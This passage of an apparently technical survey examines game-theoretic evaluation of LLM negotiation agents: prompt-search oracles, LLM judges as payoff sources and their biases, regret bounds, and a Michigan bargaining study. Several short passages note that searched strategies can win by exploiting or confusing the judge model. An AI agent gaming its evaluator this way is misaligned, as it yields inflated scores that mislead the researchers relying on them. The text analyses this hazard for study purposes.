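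A best response is the best of all possible strategies, but the shotgun oracle finds only the highest-scoring of a few candidates. That candidate may have scored highest by luck. If ten candidates were equally good, the highest score would on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high. When a language model assigns the payoffs, a candidate may also score well because its message confuses that model.

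*Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (2025) develops a theory in which each player chooses a prompt, and the language model turns that prompt into probabilities for the available actions. Even a perfect search over prompts could therefore find only the mixtures of actions that some prompt produces. If a model picked rock at least half the time whatever it was told, no prompt would make it play rock, paper and scissors evenly. This is one reason an equilibrium over prompts can differ from the ordinary Nash equilibrium of the same game. The survey *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also notes that the two can differ.

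### The proposing model's habits

Across the two runs, the oracle added "angry", "relaxed", "enthusiastic", "happy" and "sad". All five are single words for a mood, like most of the words the model started from. Neither run tested an instruction to open with an extreme demand, hide what is in the basket or wait for the other side to make the first offer, so the results don't show whether such instructions would have worked.

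Sampling more strategies from a model may not add much variety if the model keeps returning to the same ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that language models repeat themselves on open-ended questions and give answers similar to those of other models. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) extended the test to 23 models and 13 languages. Two answers from the same model had an average similarity score of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for answers from different models. An analyst who wants variety would therefore do better to ask several models than to ask one model many times.

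Researchers still disagree about how serious the problem is. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) revisits the original study's best-known example, in which 25 models wrote metaphors about time and the answers fell into two main clusters. After collecting 750 such metaphors from 15 newer models, it concludes that the evidence for the example is weak. It also objects to the baseline, because answers to the same question will resemble each other even when their ideas differ. A fair comparison would use answers known to express different ideas. The same objection applies to negotiation, where two messages about kiwis can look alike and still use different tactics, and none of the three studies counted tactics.

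The prompt can narrow the search further. In *NegotiationGym* (2025), a "coach" model reads the transcript after each negotiation and writes one new sentence of strategy for the next. The sentence must not repeat earlier advice, which encourages variety, but it must include a recognised tactic, such as anchoring or time pressure, which rules out tactics that nobody has named yet. The coach also works from a single conversation with a single opponent, so advice that fixes one lost deal may fail against other opponents.

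Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, try to change the habits by retraining the proposer. Werewolf is a party game in which two hidden werewolves try to avoid being voted out by five villagers, one of whom, the Seer, can secretly check other players' roles. The method has four steps:

1. A small language model (Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters) plays against itself. At each turn it writes several strategically different statements and makes one of them at random.
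2. A program groups similar statements into clusters, and each cluster becomes one action in a simplified game.
3. Counterfactual regret minimization solves the simplified game.
4. Further training makes the language model more likely to write statements from the clusters that the solver favours. The process then repeats with the retrained model.

In the first round, one cluster consisted of statements in which werewolves accidentally revealed their role. That cluster disappeared in later rounds, and new ones appeared in which werewolves pretended to be the Seer and invented findings, or steered suspicion away from their partner. The trained agent won more often than four earlier Werewolf agents. Retraining changed what the model proposed, while a fixed PaLM 2 could not change its own proposals in this way. Still, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can play perfectly within a limited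 set of actions and lose to a statement outside it, and their own clusters are a limited set of this kind.

### Written policies in 2025 and 2026

More recent projects search over texts longer than a single adjective, though not all of them involve a game. Bo, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Influencing LLM Multi-Agent Dialogue via Policy-Parameterized Prompts*, treat each prompt as an action and adjust how strongly it stresses a speaker's role, the conversation so far or outside evidence. They show that this changes how often speakers rebut each other or cite evidence. They don't define payoffs, so they can't say which prompt a self-interested speaker should prefer.

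*TERMS-Bench* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, uses an automatic optimiser to evolve a block of strategy advice in the prompt of a GPT-5 negotiator. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the results of practice negotiations and proposes changes, using only information that the negotiator would have had. The score is the share of the available gain that the negotiator captures, minus a penalty for serious rule violations. Like the trajectory-aware oracle, this method gives the proposer feedback, but it improves one side's prompt without solving for an equilibrium.

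In *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) revise the policies of both sides. *Fictitious play* is an old method in which each player repeatedly best-responds to the average of what the opponents have done so far. In this version, a language model first writes a policy in prose for each player. Each round, it summarises each player's policies so far, then writes each player a new policy in response to the summary of the opponents' policies. After four rounds, a summary of each player's policies becomes its final policy.

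The model plays no games while it writes, so its "best response" is only a prediction of what will work, whereas a shotgun oracle tests its candidates. The averaging is also imprecise. In game theory, the average of "be firm" and "be soft" is a player who is sometimes firm and sometimes soft. A written summary might combine them into "be moderately firm", which is a third strategy. Shen and colleagues leave open how fast their method approaches an equilibrium and which one it selects when there are several.

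Two tests evaluated the finished policies in 13 scenarios, ranging from noughts and crosses to bargaining, with payoffs computed by fixed rules. One was a tournament between nine methods. In the other, a language model attacked each policy for ten rounds, rewriting its own policy after every four matches. The tested policy's score was its lowest payoff in any round.

| Method | Tournament | Under attack |
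|---|---|---|
| One policy, never revised | 0.500 | 0.355 |
| Revision with reasoning about the opponent's views | 0.527 | 0.369 |
| Response to the opponent's latest policy only | 0.491 | 0.374 |
| Response to a summary of all past policies | 0.533 | 0.421 |

The full method leads the tournament by only a tiny margin, but it holds up noticeably better under attack. The comparison with the third row supports responding to an opponent's whole history, except in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. There, responding only to the latest policy scored much higher under attack, 0.469 against 0.125 for the full method. Shen and colleagues explain that the latest-policy version quickly settled on never cooperating, which no opponent can exploit.

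The results for negotiation are less encouraging. Averaged over the four bargaining scenarios, the full method scores 0.508 in the tournament, and a single unrevised policy scores 0.509. Under attack, the full method averages 0.496 and the single policy 0.469.

The attacks are also relevant to the oracles that Gemp and colleagues never ran. On average, every method's payoff fell during the early rounds, and most reached their lowest point between the second and fourth. An attacker that could study past matches found weaknesses its first attempt had missed. A search that stops after one batch of suggestions made without feedback, as the shotgun oracle does at each step, would probably miss some of these weaknesses too.

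## Language-model judges as the source of payoffs

In the tests by Shen and colleagues, a program computed each payoff from fixed rules. In DeepMind's trading and scheduling games, the players wrote free text, so another prompted PaLM 2 model read each finished dialogue and assigned a payoff to each player. The regrets, the equilibria and the choice of new strategies all depend on these payoffs. Errors in them are more troublesome than ordinary noise, because a search for high scores tends to find strategies that the judge scores too highly.

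### Computed payoffs and judged payoffs

A program can compute a payoff when the outcome comes in a fixed form. If two negotiators finish by submitting a price, the seller's payoff is the price minus the seller's cost. In Werewolf, the votes and the roles determine who wins. When agents bargain over books, hats and basketballs, each agent's payoff is the total value of the items it receives.

Assigning payoffs to a free conversation requires determining what the parties agreed, if anything, and then what the agreement is worth. In *chat_games*, the language-model judge does both. The analyst writes a payoff prompt for the game, sets the lowest and highest possible payoffs, and can add prompts that first summarize the relevant facts from the dialogue. The judge writes out its reasoning, and the code extracts the payoff from its answer.

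An analyst could instead ask the judge only for the terms of the deal ("David gives three kiwis, Yair gives one apple") and leave the arithmetic to a program. The program could also check that each trader owns the fruit on offer, which would have caught Yair's second banana. The judge would still have to read the dialogue correctly, but a person can easily check a list of terms.

Some payoffs can't be calculated from the terms of an agreement. Gemp and colleagues suggest a judge that estimates how content "Alice" is with a conversation, or one that values a business deal more highly when the parties keep a good relationship. Debate scores are similar because they depend on a judgment about who argued better. A program can't replace the judge in these cases, and it may be unclear what a correct score would be.

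### How accurate was the PaLM 2 judge?

Researchers need dialogues with known correct payoffs to measure a judge's errors. Gemp and colleagues note that hand-written code can't easily extract the deal from a natural conversation, so they built test dialogues from templates, with 1,000 scenarios for each type of outcome. The larger PaLM 2 model had an average error of 7% of the payoff range in scheduling and 6% in fruit trading.

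The judge also got the sign of the payoff wrong in 16% of valid scheduling agreements. No day has a negative value in that game, so the judge presumably scored many of these meetings as if no one had agreed to meet. The average error can be low despite failures this frequent. If a judge scored 84% of agreements perfectly and gave zero to the other 16%, each worth half the range, its average error would be only 8% of the range.

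Template dialogues are probably easier to read than real ones, in which speakers hedge, change their minds or stop halfway. When a conversation in the fruit game ended with a counter-offer, the judge sometimes assumed that a trade had gone through and calculated its value. The printed conversation between David and Yair ends this way. With the values invented earlier, a judge that made this mistake would give David 3 and Yair 7, although both should get 0.

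This mistake favours some strategies over others. In the firm-or-soft game, two firm negotiators reach no deal and get 0 each. Suppose their conversation always hits the message cap just after one of them demands 6 and offers the other 2, and the judge treats this last demand as accepted a quarter of the time. Each negotiator is equally likely to have made it, so their average share when it is accepted is 4, and the judge credits each with an average of $\tfrac14 \cdot 4 = 1$ instead of 0. In the mixed equilibrium the solver then finds, players are firm two-thirds of the time instead of half. Players who did this would actually earn an average of 2.22 each, compared with 3 in the correct mixed equilibrium.

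The judge's errors can be compared with the solver's gains only if both are on the same scale. The later version of the paper doesn't state the payoff range for scheduling. If the range is 0 to 1, the CFR gain of 0.037 is about half the judge's average error of 7%. If the range is wider, the gain is a smaller fraction of the error. In the February version, the scheduling gain was 8% of the range, close to the judge's error. This comparison is rough because the smaller and less accurate PaLM 2 model judged the February games.

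The gain could be real even though the judge's error is as large. The 7% error is for single readings, while the gain is averaged over many dialogues and games. Errors that raise both strategies' scores equally also cancel when the scores are compared. The danger is that the judge's errors favour the strategy the solver picks, since the solver uses the judge's scores to pick it.

### How much regret a payoff error can cause

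Game theory gives a limit on the damage. Suppose that every payoff in the table is wrong by at most $e$. Write $u_i$ for player $i$'s true payoff and $\hat u_i$ for the estimate, and let $\sigma$ be a Nash equilibrium of the estimated game. For any alternative strategy $s'$ of player $i$,

$$u_i(s', \sigma_{-i}) \;\le\; \hat u_i(s', \sigma_{-i}) + e \;\le\; \hat u_i(\sigma) + e \;\le\; u_i(\sigma) + 2e.$$

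The first and last steps hold because an average of numbers that are each off by at most $e$ is also off by at most $e$. The middle step holds because $\sigma$ is an equilibrium of the estimated game, so no player can gain by deviating in that game. Therefore, no player can gain more than $2e$ by deviating in the true game. Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018) state this result for games with any number of players in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*. The same three steps work for a coarse correlated equilibrium, which the DeepMind solvers were guaranteed to approach.

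The limit is $2e$ because the judge can score one option too low by $e$ and another too high by $e$. Suppose a player chooses between an option worth 5 and one worth 3, and the judge scores both at 4. Each score is off by 1, and if the solver picks the worse option, the player loses 2. The loss is usually smaller. In the example with the counter-offers, one payoff was wrong by 1, so the bound on regret was 2, but the actual regret was 0.44.

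Solvers also stop before they reach an exact equilibrium. If a player could still gain $\gamma$ in the estimated game, the bound becomes $2e + \gamma$, as *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) shows. Small NashConv values in the estimated game, such as the DeepMind figures, mean that $\gamma$ is small, but they don't measure $e$.

Wellman and colleagues also show how to avoid missing an equilibrium. Every true equilibrium has a regret of at most $2e$ in the estimated game, so an analyst who keeps all mixtures with a regret of up to $2e$ in that game will miss none, but some of those mixtures may have a true regret of up to $4e$.

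The bound depends on the largest error in the table, so the PaLM 2 judge's average error can't replace $e$. Even if every entry were accurate to within 7% of the range, the guarantee would allow each player a regret of 14%, more than the 8% that the solver gained in the February scheduling games.

### Near-ties and jumping mixtures

Low regret doesn't mean that the solver has found the right mixture. Suppose a calm tone is worth 5.00 against every opponent and an assertive tone is worth 5.01. The correct solution is to always be assertive. If the judge overrates calm by 0.02, the solution changes to always being calm, but a player who follows it loses only 0.01.

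Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, state this contrast formally for two-player zero-sum games. If the players' strategies stay fixed while the payoffs change, NashConv changes by at most twice the largest change in any payoff, but the equilibrium that a solver returns is not stable in this way.

Their example is matching pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails. One player wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. The winner gains a tiny amount $\epsilon$, and the loser loses the same amount. As long as $\epsilon$ is positive, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads half the time. If $\epsilon$ is zero, every pair of strategies is an equilibrium, and a solver that breaks ties by returning a single strategy may recommend heads every time. Changing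 the payoffs by $\epsilon$ can therefore move the recommended probability of heads from 50% to 100%.

The DeepMind results appear largely as shares. In the fruit run, the shares alone don't show whether "calm" was much worse than the dominant tones or lost by an amount smaller than the judge's errors. Reporting each strategy's payoff against the final mixture would show which.

### Random error, bias and search

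A judge's score for a dialogue can contain both random error and bias. *Random error* varies from one reading to the next, so averaging reduces it. If single scores have a standard deviation of 2, the average of 100 independent scores has a standard error of 0.2. *Bias* remains however many dialogues the judge reads, so if a judge overrates assertive messages by 1, their average score will also be 1 too high.

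A judge's bias distorts the equilibria only if it depends on the player's own strategy. A judge that adds 1 to every score, for example, leaves every best response unchanged, so the equilibria don't change. The Nash bargaining solution is more sensitive because it compares products of the players' gains over a fallback. A judge that adds 1 to every deal but not to the fallback changes those products.

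Analysts can estimate the effect of random error by *bootstrapping*, or drawing new samples from the data already collected. Wellman and colleagues apply it to a small auction with 20 simulated runs for each combination of strategies. They solve the table of averages, redraw 20 results per combination with replacement, and calculate the regret of the original solution in the redrawn table. Over 50 redraws, the regret averaged 0.24, and the 95% level was 0.72. The true regret was 0.01.

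Bootstrapping can't detect bias in the judge. If the judge scores a strategy 1 point too high every time, every resample contains the same error. Making the judge more consistent by setting its temperature (the amount of randomness in its output) to zero doesn't help either, because it will probably repeat its wrong verdicts along with its right ones.

Searching for strategies makes both kinds of error worse. The more candidates the shotgun oracle tests, the more likely it is to pick one whose payoff is overestimated by chance. If the candidates are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the top scorer is overrated on average by about 1.54 standard errors among 10 candidates and 2.51 among 100. With a true payoff of 3.0 and a standard error of 0.5, the top scorer would average about 3.8 among 10 candidates and 4.3 among 100, even though the two strategies are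 equally good.

Real candidates differ in quality as well as luck. Suppose that their true payoffs, the judge's bias towards them and the random error all vary independently and normally, each with a standard deviation of 1. The scores, which are the sum of the three, then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt 3 \approx 1.73$, and the best of 100 candidates scores about $2.51 \times 1.73 \approx 4.3$ above the average one. Only a third of that lead, about 1.4, is a real advantage, and the rest comes from bias and random error.

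Running new conversations with new random seeds would remove the effect of luck, and the winner's average lead would fall to about 2.9. That lead would still include the judge's bias, because the same judge would score the new conversations and overrate the same strategy.

The search is still useful in this example. The best of 10 candidates has a real lead of about 0.9, and increasing the number of candidates to 100 finds a strategy that is better but also more overrated. The search works less well if a few candidates exploit a large flaw in the judge, because they will then get most of the highest scores. PSRO repeats the selection every round, and the overrated strategies it adds can become opponents for the next candidates.

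### Position, length and self-preference

Most evidence about judges' biases comes from a different task, in which a language model compares two chatbot answers to the same question. Researchers have repeatedly found that judges prefer answers in a certain position, longer answers, and answers they wrote themselves. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) summarises earlier work and gives typical bias sizes of 5–15% for position, 10–20% for length and 10–25% for answers from the judge's own model family.

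Recent measurements of position and length bias are often lower. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a standard set of chat questions, and found a length bias below 0.011 for all of them, where 0 means no bias. It cautions against generalising the length result, which comes from one way of asking and one way of measuring length. Position bias averaged 0.020 across three Anthropic models and was 0.004 for Kimi K2.5.

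A judge with little bias can still be inaccurate. On JudgeBench, a collection of harder comparisons, the same study measured agreement with the correct verdicts by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kimi K2.5 had almost no position bias but scored 0.720, below Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.875. GPT-5.4 scored 0.606, up from 0.309 for the older GPT-4o. Judges have improved, but the choice of judge can still matter a great deal.

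Two other papers found larger effects of length. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tests judges that read images as well as text, found that some strongly preferred the longer of two answers with the same meaning. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five models tested favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. When the longer answer really was more complete, all five chose it at least 88% of the time, so preferring a longer answer isn't always a mistake.

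The evidence on self-preference is also mixed. MM-JudgeBias found that judges tended to score their own outputs higher. In one set of comparisons between Gemini and Claude answers, *Judging the Judges* found that judges didn't consistently prefer answers from their own model family.

These biases would affect a negotiation in different ways:

- *Position*: A researcher can show two chatbot answers in either order, but a dialogue has a fixed first and last speaker. Running every pair of strategies in both speaking orders prevents a judge that favours the last speaker from always favouring the same strategy.
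- *Length*: Instructions such as "enthusiastic" may produce longer messages than "calm". A judge that rewards length would then raise the payoff of enthusiasm whether or not it leads to better trades.
- *Self-preference*: In the DeepMind games, PaLM 2 wrote the messages for both players, so self-preference would have had little to distinguish between them. It matters more in a meta-game between agents from different companies, when the judge belongs to one of them.

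Tone may be a more direct problem for these games. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites earlier findings that the sentiment of an answer influences judges, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* reports that judges reward a confident tone even when the content is wrong. Such preferences can have little effect on the payoff when the judge only has to extract the terms of a fruit trade. But if the payoff is the judge's score for persuasiveness or satisfaction, "assertive" could become an equilibrium strategy because the judge favors assertive writing.

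The benchmarks mostly use ordinary answers, so they may understate the judge errors that a search will find. Text with little content, or text aimed at the judge, can also get high scores, and an oracle that selects by those scores will keep it.

### Verdicts that go in circles

A judge that compares texts in pairs may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such verdicts are *non-transitive*, and no ranking can agree with all three.

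*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a judge's verdicts are non-transitive. For each instruction in AlpacaEval, a common test set, a judge compared every pair of answers from three chat models, in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive for 4% to 8% of the instructions, depending on which three models were compared. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was 21% to 23%. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive most often when all three models were about equally good.

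A few contradictions of this kind can change an equilibrium completely. Suppose that two players each submit one of three texts and the judge names a winner:

| Pairing | True chance that the first text wins | Judge's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 55% |
| B against C | 55% | 55% |
| A against C | 60% | 45% |

On the true figures, A is at least as likely to win as to lose against every text, and the only equilibrium is to submit A every time. The judge gets one entry wrong, the one for A against C, so in its figures A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, as in rock-paper-scissors. Because of this error, the equilibrium appears to be to choose at random, with each text submitted a third of the time and the weakest as often as the strongest.

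The even mixture has modest regret. It wins half the time against itself, and switching to A would raise this to 55%. But an analyst who reads the mixture as a finding about the game would draw the wrong conclusion. An oracle could also keep adding strategies around the circle, each of which the judge prefers to the previous one, without any improvement in quality.

Averaging a judge's verdicts reduces cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Xu, Ruis and colleagues found no cycles among 20 chat models when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions and both presentation orders. They found a few when they used one call per comparison, with the order chosen at random. Each entry in an empirical game's payoff table is also an average, so random inconsistency in a judge's verdicts should rarely create a cycle there, though a consistent preference that depends on the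 pairing could.

Changing the judge's prompt seems to help less. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that earlier researchers tried six prompt templates with limited success, so it proposes cleaning judges' training data. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that asking the judge to reason before comparing two texts made its verdicts more accurate but less transitive.

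Another option is to score each text separately and compare the scores, which rules out circular rankings because numbers always have an order. The DeepMind judge did something similar by giving each player a payoff for each dialogue. However, *Who can we trust?* (2026) cites earlier work finding that pairwise comparisons tend to be more stable than separate scores and agree better with human judgments. An analyst may therefore have to choose between comparisons that can contradict each other and scores that are less accurate.

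Some cycles among strategies come from the game rather than from a judge's mistakes. Rock-paper-scissors has one, human preferences can be non-transitive, and bluffing may beat caution but lose to an opponent who asks for evidence. The payoff table can't show whether a cycle comes from the game or the judge, so the analyst needs verdicts from another source.

### Second judges, people and verifiable outcomes

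Using several judges is the easiest check. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time, but only 80% if they all make the same mistakes. The opposite length preferences in *Judging the Judges* suggest that models from different companies would cancel some of each other's biases. *Who can we trust?* goes beyond a simple vote by estimating how reliable each judge is on each comparison. These estimates can identify a judge that often disagrees with the others, but they would miss a bias that all the judges share, because the judges would agree with each other.

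A *held-out judge* takes no part in the search and scores only the final strategies. If a strategy gains 2 points according to the judge that selected it but none according to the held-out judge, the gain probably came from a quirk of the first judge. This test stops working if the analyst keeps revising strategies until they pass, because that selects for the held-out judge's errors too. The held-out judge should also be a different model. In the February version of the DeepMind paper, the same PaLM 2 model wrote the messages and checked whether each one matched its instruction, so it could have misinterpreted an instruction the same way in both steps.

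People can check whether the judges share a bias, but they are slower and more expensive than the models, so it matters which dialogues they read. Finding no errors in 100 randomly chosen dialogues suggests an error rate below about 3%. That would be reassuring for a fixed set of conversations, but an oracle may have found a strategy that triggers the rare error every time. Reviewers should therefore concentrate on dialogues from the strategies that the search selected, and on near-ties where an error could change the equilibrium. Gemp and colleagues similarly suggest using *active learning*, methods for choosing which examples are most worth labelling, when people supply the payoffs.

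Analysts can also use human scores to correct the judge's scores. If people score a sample of dialogues from the assertive strategy an average of 1 point lower than the judge does, the analyst can subtract 1 from the payoff entries for that strategy. If the bias depends on the opponent, each combination of strategies needs its own correction. These corrections also have sampling error. People can disagree about payoffs such as satisfaction, and using their average score is then more a choice of standard than a measurement.

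When the outcome is a deal, the most dependable remedy is to compute the payoffs from its terms instead of having a language model judge it. The simulation can require both players to submit the final terms in a fixed form and count missing or conflicting forms as no deal. David's unanswered counter-offer would then be worth nothing to either trader. The form changes the game, because a player can now agree to one thing in conversation and submit another, and the rule for conflicting forms determines whether this benefits the player. The computed payoffs also leave out anything the terms don't cover, such as whether the two sides would be willing to deal with each other again.

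## Bargaining between prompted models: the Michigan study

Researchers at the University of Michigan compared commercial language models in a negotiation game and presented the results at a 2025 workshop. The players divide a fixed set of items, and each player has a set value for each item, so a program can compute every payoff. In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues treat each combination of a model and a prompt as one strategy, enter the average payoffs in a table, and solve it as a meta-game. One of the researchers is Michael Wellman, whose group had developed EGTA for auctions and trading contests.

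The DeepMind experiments varied only the instructions. The Michigan study also varies the model, so its table can show how one company's model performs against another's.

### A desk and three lamps

Two players take turns proposing how to divide several items. Each knows its own value for every item but not the other player's values. Each also has an *outside option*, a payoff it receives if there is no deal. Payoffs shrink over time, which economists call *discounting*. The talks last at most three or five rounds, depending on the version of the game.

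For an invented example, take Ana and Ben, who are dividing a desk and three lamps:

| | Value to Ana | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Each lamp | 10 | 30 |
| Desk | 70 | 10 |
| All four items | 100 | 100 |
| Outside option | 40 | 40 |

Every counter-offer reduces all payoffs, including the outside options, by 10%.

Ana opens by asking for the desk and two lamps, which would give her 90 and Ben 30. Ben could get 40 by walking away, so he should not accept. He instead proposes that Ana take the desk and he take the lamps, and she agrees. After one counter-offer, she gets $0.9 \times 70 = 63$ and he gets $0.9 \times 90 = 81$. If Ana had opened with this division, they would have received 70 and 90.

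Ana could also have repeated her original demand. If Ben then gave in, she would get $0.81 \times 90 = 72.9$ and he would get 24.3. If he walked away, each would get $0.81 \times 40 = 32.4$. Repeating the demand is therefore the better choice only if Ben gives in more than about 76% of the time. Ana doesn't know Ben's values, but she can guess from his counter-offer that he cares more about lamps than the desk.

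The study scores agents by regret and by two measures of the pair's joint outcome. *Welfare* is the sum of the two payoffs, which is 144 in the deal that Ana and Ben reached and would be 97.2 if Ben gave in to the repeated demand. A division is *envy-free* if neither player would rather have the other's items. Ana and Ben's deal is envy-free because Ana values her desk at 70 and Ben's three lamps at 30, while Ben values the desk at only 10. If Ben gave in, he would envy Ana because he would value his one lamp at 30 and her desk and two lamps at 70.

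### Seven levels of advice

The Michigan team wrote seven prompts. The shortest contains only the rules of the game, and each longer prompt adds guidance to the one before it. The longest includes advice on inferring what the opponent values. The team tried the prompts on five models from 2024 and early 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini. o3-mini is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before it answers.

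Five models and seven prompts make 35 possible agents, which would form 630 pairs, including pairs of two copies of the same agent. The team narrowed the list to nine agents, which form 45 pairs, by looking for the prompts that best reduced each model's blatant mistakes. The clearest example is accepting an offer below one's outside option, which no belief about the opponent can justify.

Choosing prompts this way keeps the table small enough to fill in, but it is not a search for a best response. A prompt that makes a model bargain harder could raise its payoff while causing more mistakes, and the selection would probably drop it. The equilibria therefore don't show how the 26 discarded combinations would have done against the nine that remained.

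When a model improves from one nested prompt to the next, the added text is the likely reason. With unrelated prompts, the reason would be harder to identify. But the design doesn't test the added text by itself. Advice about the opponent's values, for example, may help only if earlier lines have already told the model to compare every offer with its outside option.

Each agent in the Michigan study keeps the same prompt throughout the negotiation and chooses how to respond to each offer. An agent is therefore a complete strategy in the game-theoretic sense, but it is hard to describe. For example, an equilibrium that put all its weight on o3-mini prompted with only the rules would specify a model and a prompt, but you would still have to read the negotiations to find out how that agent responds to a low offer.

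### Simple opponents and a trained one

The team added three hand-written strategies that represent extreme attitudes to negotiation, including a rigid one called "tough". Such baselines can reveal a weakness that several language models share. If every model in a table gives in to repeated demands but none makes them, the table does not show the weakness.

The team also trained a policy with Regularized Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), the reinforcement-learning method that DeepMind used in its 2022 program for the board game Stratego. An R-NaD policy plays against itself, and a penalty discourages it from moving too far from a reference policy. When the policy settles, it becomes the new reference, and training continues. DeepMind developed the method for zero-sum games, so its success in Stratego does not guarantee strong play in bargaining, where both sides can gain. Unlike the language models,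 the R-NaD policy was trained on the bargaining game before its matches.

### The maximum-entropy equilibrium

One simple way to rank the agents would be to average each one's payoff against all the others. This gives every opponent equal weight, so an agent could rise in the ranking by beating opponents that nobody would choose to use. Li and Wellman (2024), in *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, use a different score, which they call *NE-regret*. They first find a symmetric equilibrium $\sigma^*$ of the table, one in which every player uses the same mixture of agents. They then calculate how much an agent $\pi$ loses against that mixture compared with the best agent available:

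$$\text{Regret}(\pi, \sigma^*) = \max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \sigma^*) - u(\pi, \sigma^*)$$

Here $u(\pi, \sigma^*)$ is the average payoff of $\pi$ against opponents drawn from $\sigma^*$. Any agent played with positive probability in the equilibrium has zero regret.

A payoff table can have several symmetric equilibria, and an agent's regret depends on which one the analyst picks. Suppose agents A and B follow different conventions for making offers, and each earns 4 against its own convention and 0 against the other. The symmetric equilibria are everyone using A, everyone using B, and an even mixture in which each player earns 2 on average. Suppose a third agent, C, earns 3 against A and 0 against B, and is not part of any equilibrium. Its regret is $4 - 3 = 1$ if everyone uses A and $4 - 0 = 4$ if everyone uses B. Against the even mixture it averages 1.5, so its regret is 0.5.

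To score all agents against the same opponents, Li and Wellman choose the equilibrium with the highest *entropy*, a measure of how widely a mixture spreads its probability:

$$H(\sigma) = -\sum_{\pi} \sigma(\pi)\log \sigma(\pi)$$

Entropy is zero when a player always uses one agent and $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ when a player mixes two agents evenly. In the example, the rule selects the mixture of A and B. The reasoning is that a more varied set of capable opponents rewards agents that can cope with different opponents.

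Finding this equilibrium is hard in general, but a computer can approximate it for two-player tables of modest size. Li and Wellman use an optimisation program with a yes-or-no variable for whether the mixture leaves out each agent. Agents in the mixture must all earn the same payoff, and agents outside it must not earn more. Among the mixtures that meet these conditions, the program looks for the one with the highest entropy.

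The rule doesn't always select a single equilibrium. Every equilibrium that uses a single agent has zero entropy, so if a table has two of these and no mixed equilibrium, they tie. Near-copies of one agent in the list can also change which equilibrium the rule selects.

### Solving the table a thousand times

Smithline and colleagues use the maximum-entropy equilibrium as their common yardstick and estimate its uncertainty by bootstrapping. The procedure has five steps:

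1. Have each pair of agents negotiate in about 200 settings, with different items, values and outside options.
2. Draw a new sample from these results with replacement, and average it to make a payoff table.
3. Find the maximum-entropy equilibrium of that table.
4. Calculate each agent's regret against the equilibrium, along with the welfare and fairness of its deals.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 1,000 resampled tables, and report how the results vary.

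The previous section's auction example kept one solution fixed and calculated its regret in each redrawn table. The Michigan procedure finds a new equilibrium each time, so an agent's regret can change because its own payoffs or its equilibrium opponents changed. If the solution switches between two very different mixtures, the spread of regrets will reflect this.

Li and Wellman developed the procedure for agents trained by reinforcement learning, and they resample whole training runs. The same algorithm can learn different bargaining conventions from different random seeds, so a result from one run may not hold for the next. Nobody can retrain GPT-4o a dozen times to make the equivalent check, but testing several paraphrases of each prompt would come closer. With only one wording for each level of advice, the bootstrap can show that an agent's lead doesn't depend on a few lucky settings,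 but not that the lead would hold if the prompt were reworded.

### The lead of the OpenAI models

Smithline and colleagues found that, among the nine language-model agents and the baselines, the OpenAI models, o3-mini and GPT-4o, combined welfare and fairness best and had the lowest *exploitability*. Exploitability usually means how much an opponent can gain by tailoring its play to an agent. Regret against an equilibrium instead measures how much payoff the agent itself loses, compared only with the other agents in the table.

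Regrets are easiest to interpret when one agent makes up the whole equilibrium. If that agent were o3-mini, a rival with a regret of 20 would earn 20 less against o3-mini than o3-mini earns against a copy of itself. The regret would not measure how the rival does against GPT-4o or Gemini, so two agents with similar regrets could have very different results against the other agents.

In that case, o3-mini's ability to make good deals with itself would count in its favour. Two copies of one model may interpret each other's offers more easily than two different models would. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which studies bargaining in supply chains, finds that behaviour between copies of a model doesn't carry over directly to mixed pairs. The equilibrium requires that no other agent earn more against o3-mini than a copy of o3-mini does, but this doesn't determine which side earns more in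 a mixed pair. For a company that will mostly face other companies' models, the payoffs in those mixed pairs matter more than the equilibrium.

Two language models without practice at this game did better on these measures than R-NaD, a policy trained on it. However, about 200 settings per pair may be too few to distinguish agents with similar scores. Outperforming R-NaD is more informative than outperforming other language models, because R-NaD doesn't share the tendencies that language models may have in common.

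### What a rigid opponent exposes

The tough strategy exposed systematic weaknesses in Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models. Smithline and colleagues take this as evidence for the value of adversarial testing, in which an agent faces opponents that probe for its flaws.

Ana's choice shows how a rigid strategy can do well against some opponents and badly against others. Repeating her demand for the desk and two lamps earns her 72.9 if her opponent gives in and 32.4 if her opponent walks away. Accepting the compromise earns her 63 in either case. If the equilibrium consists almost entirely of agents that walk away from bad offers, her regret for repeating the demand is $63 - 32.4 = 30.6$, regardless of how much she could have gained from opponents who give in.

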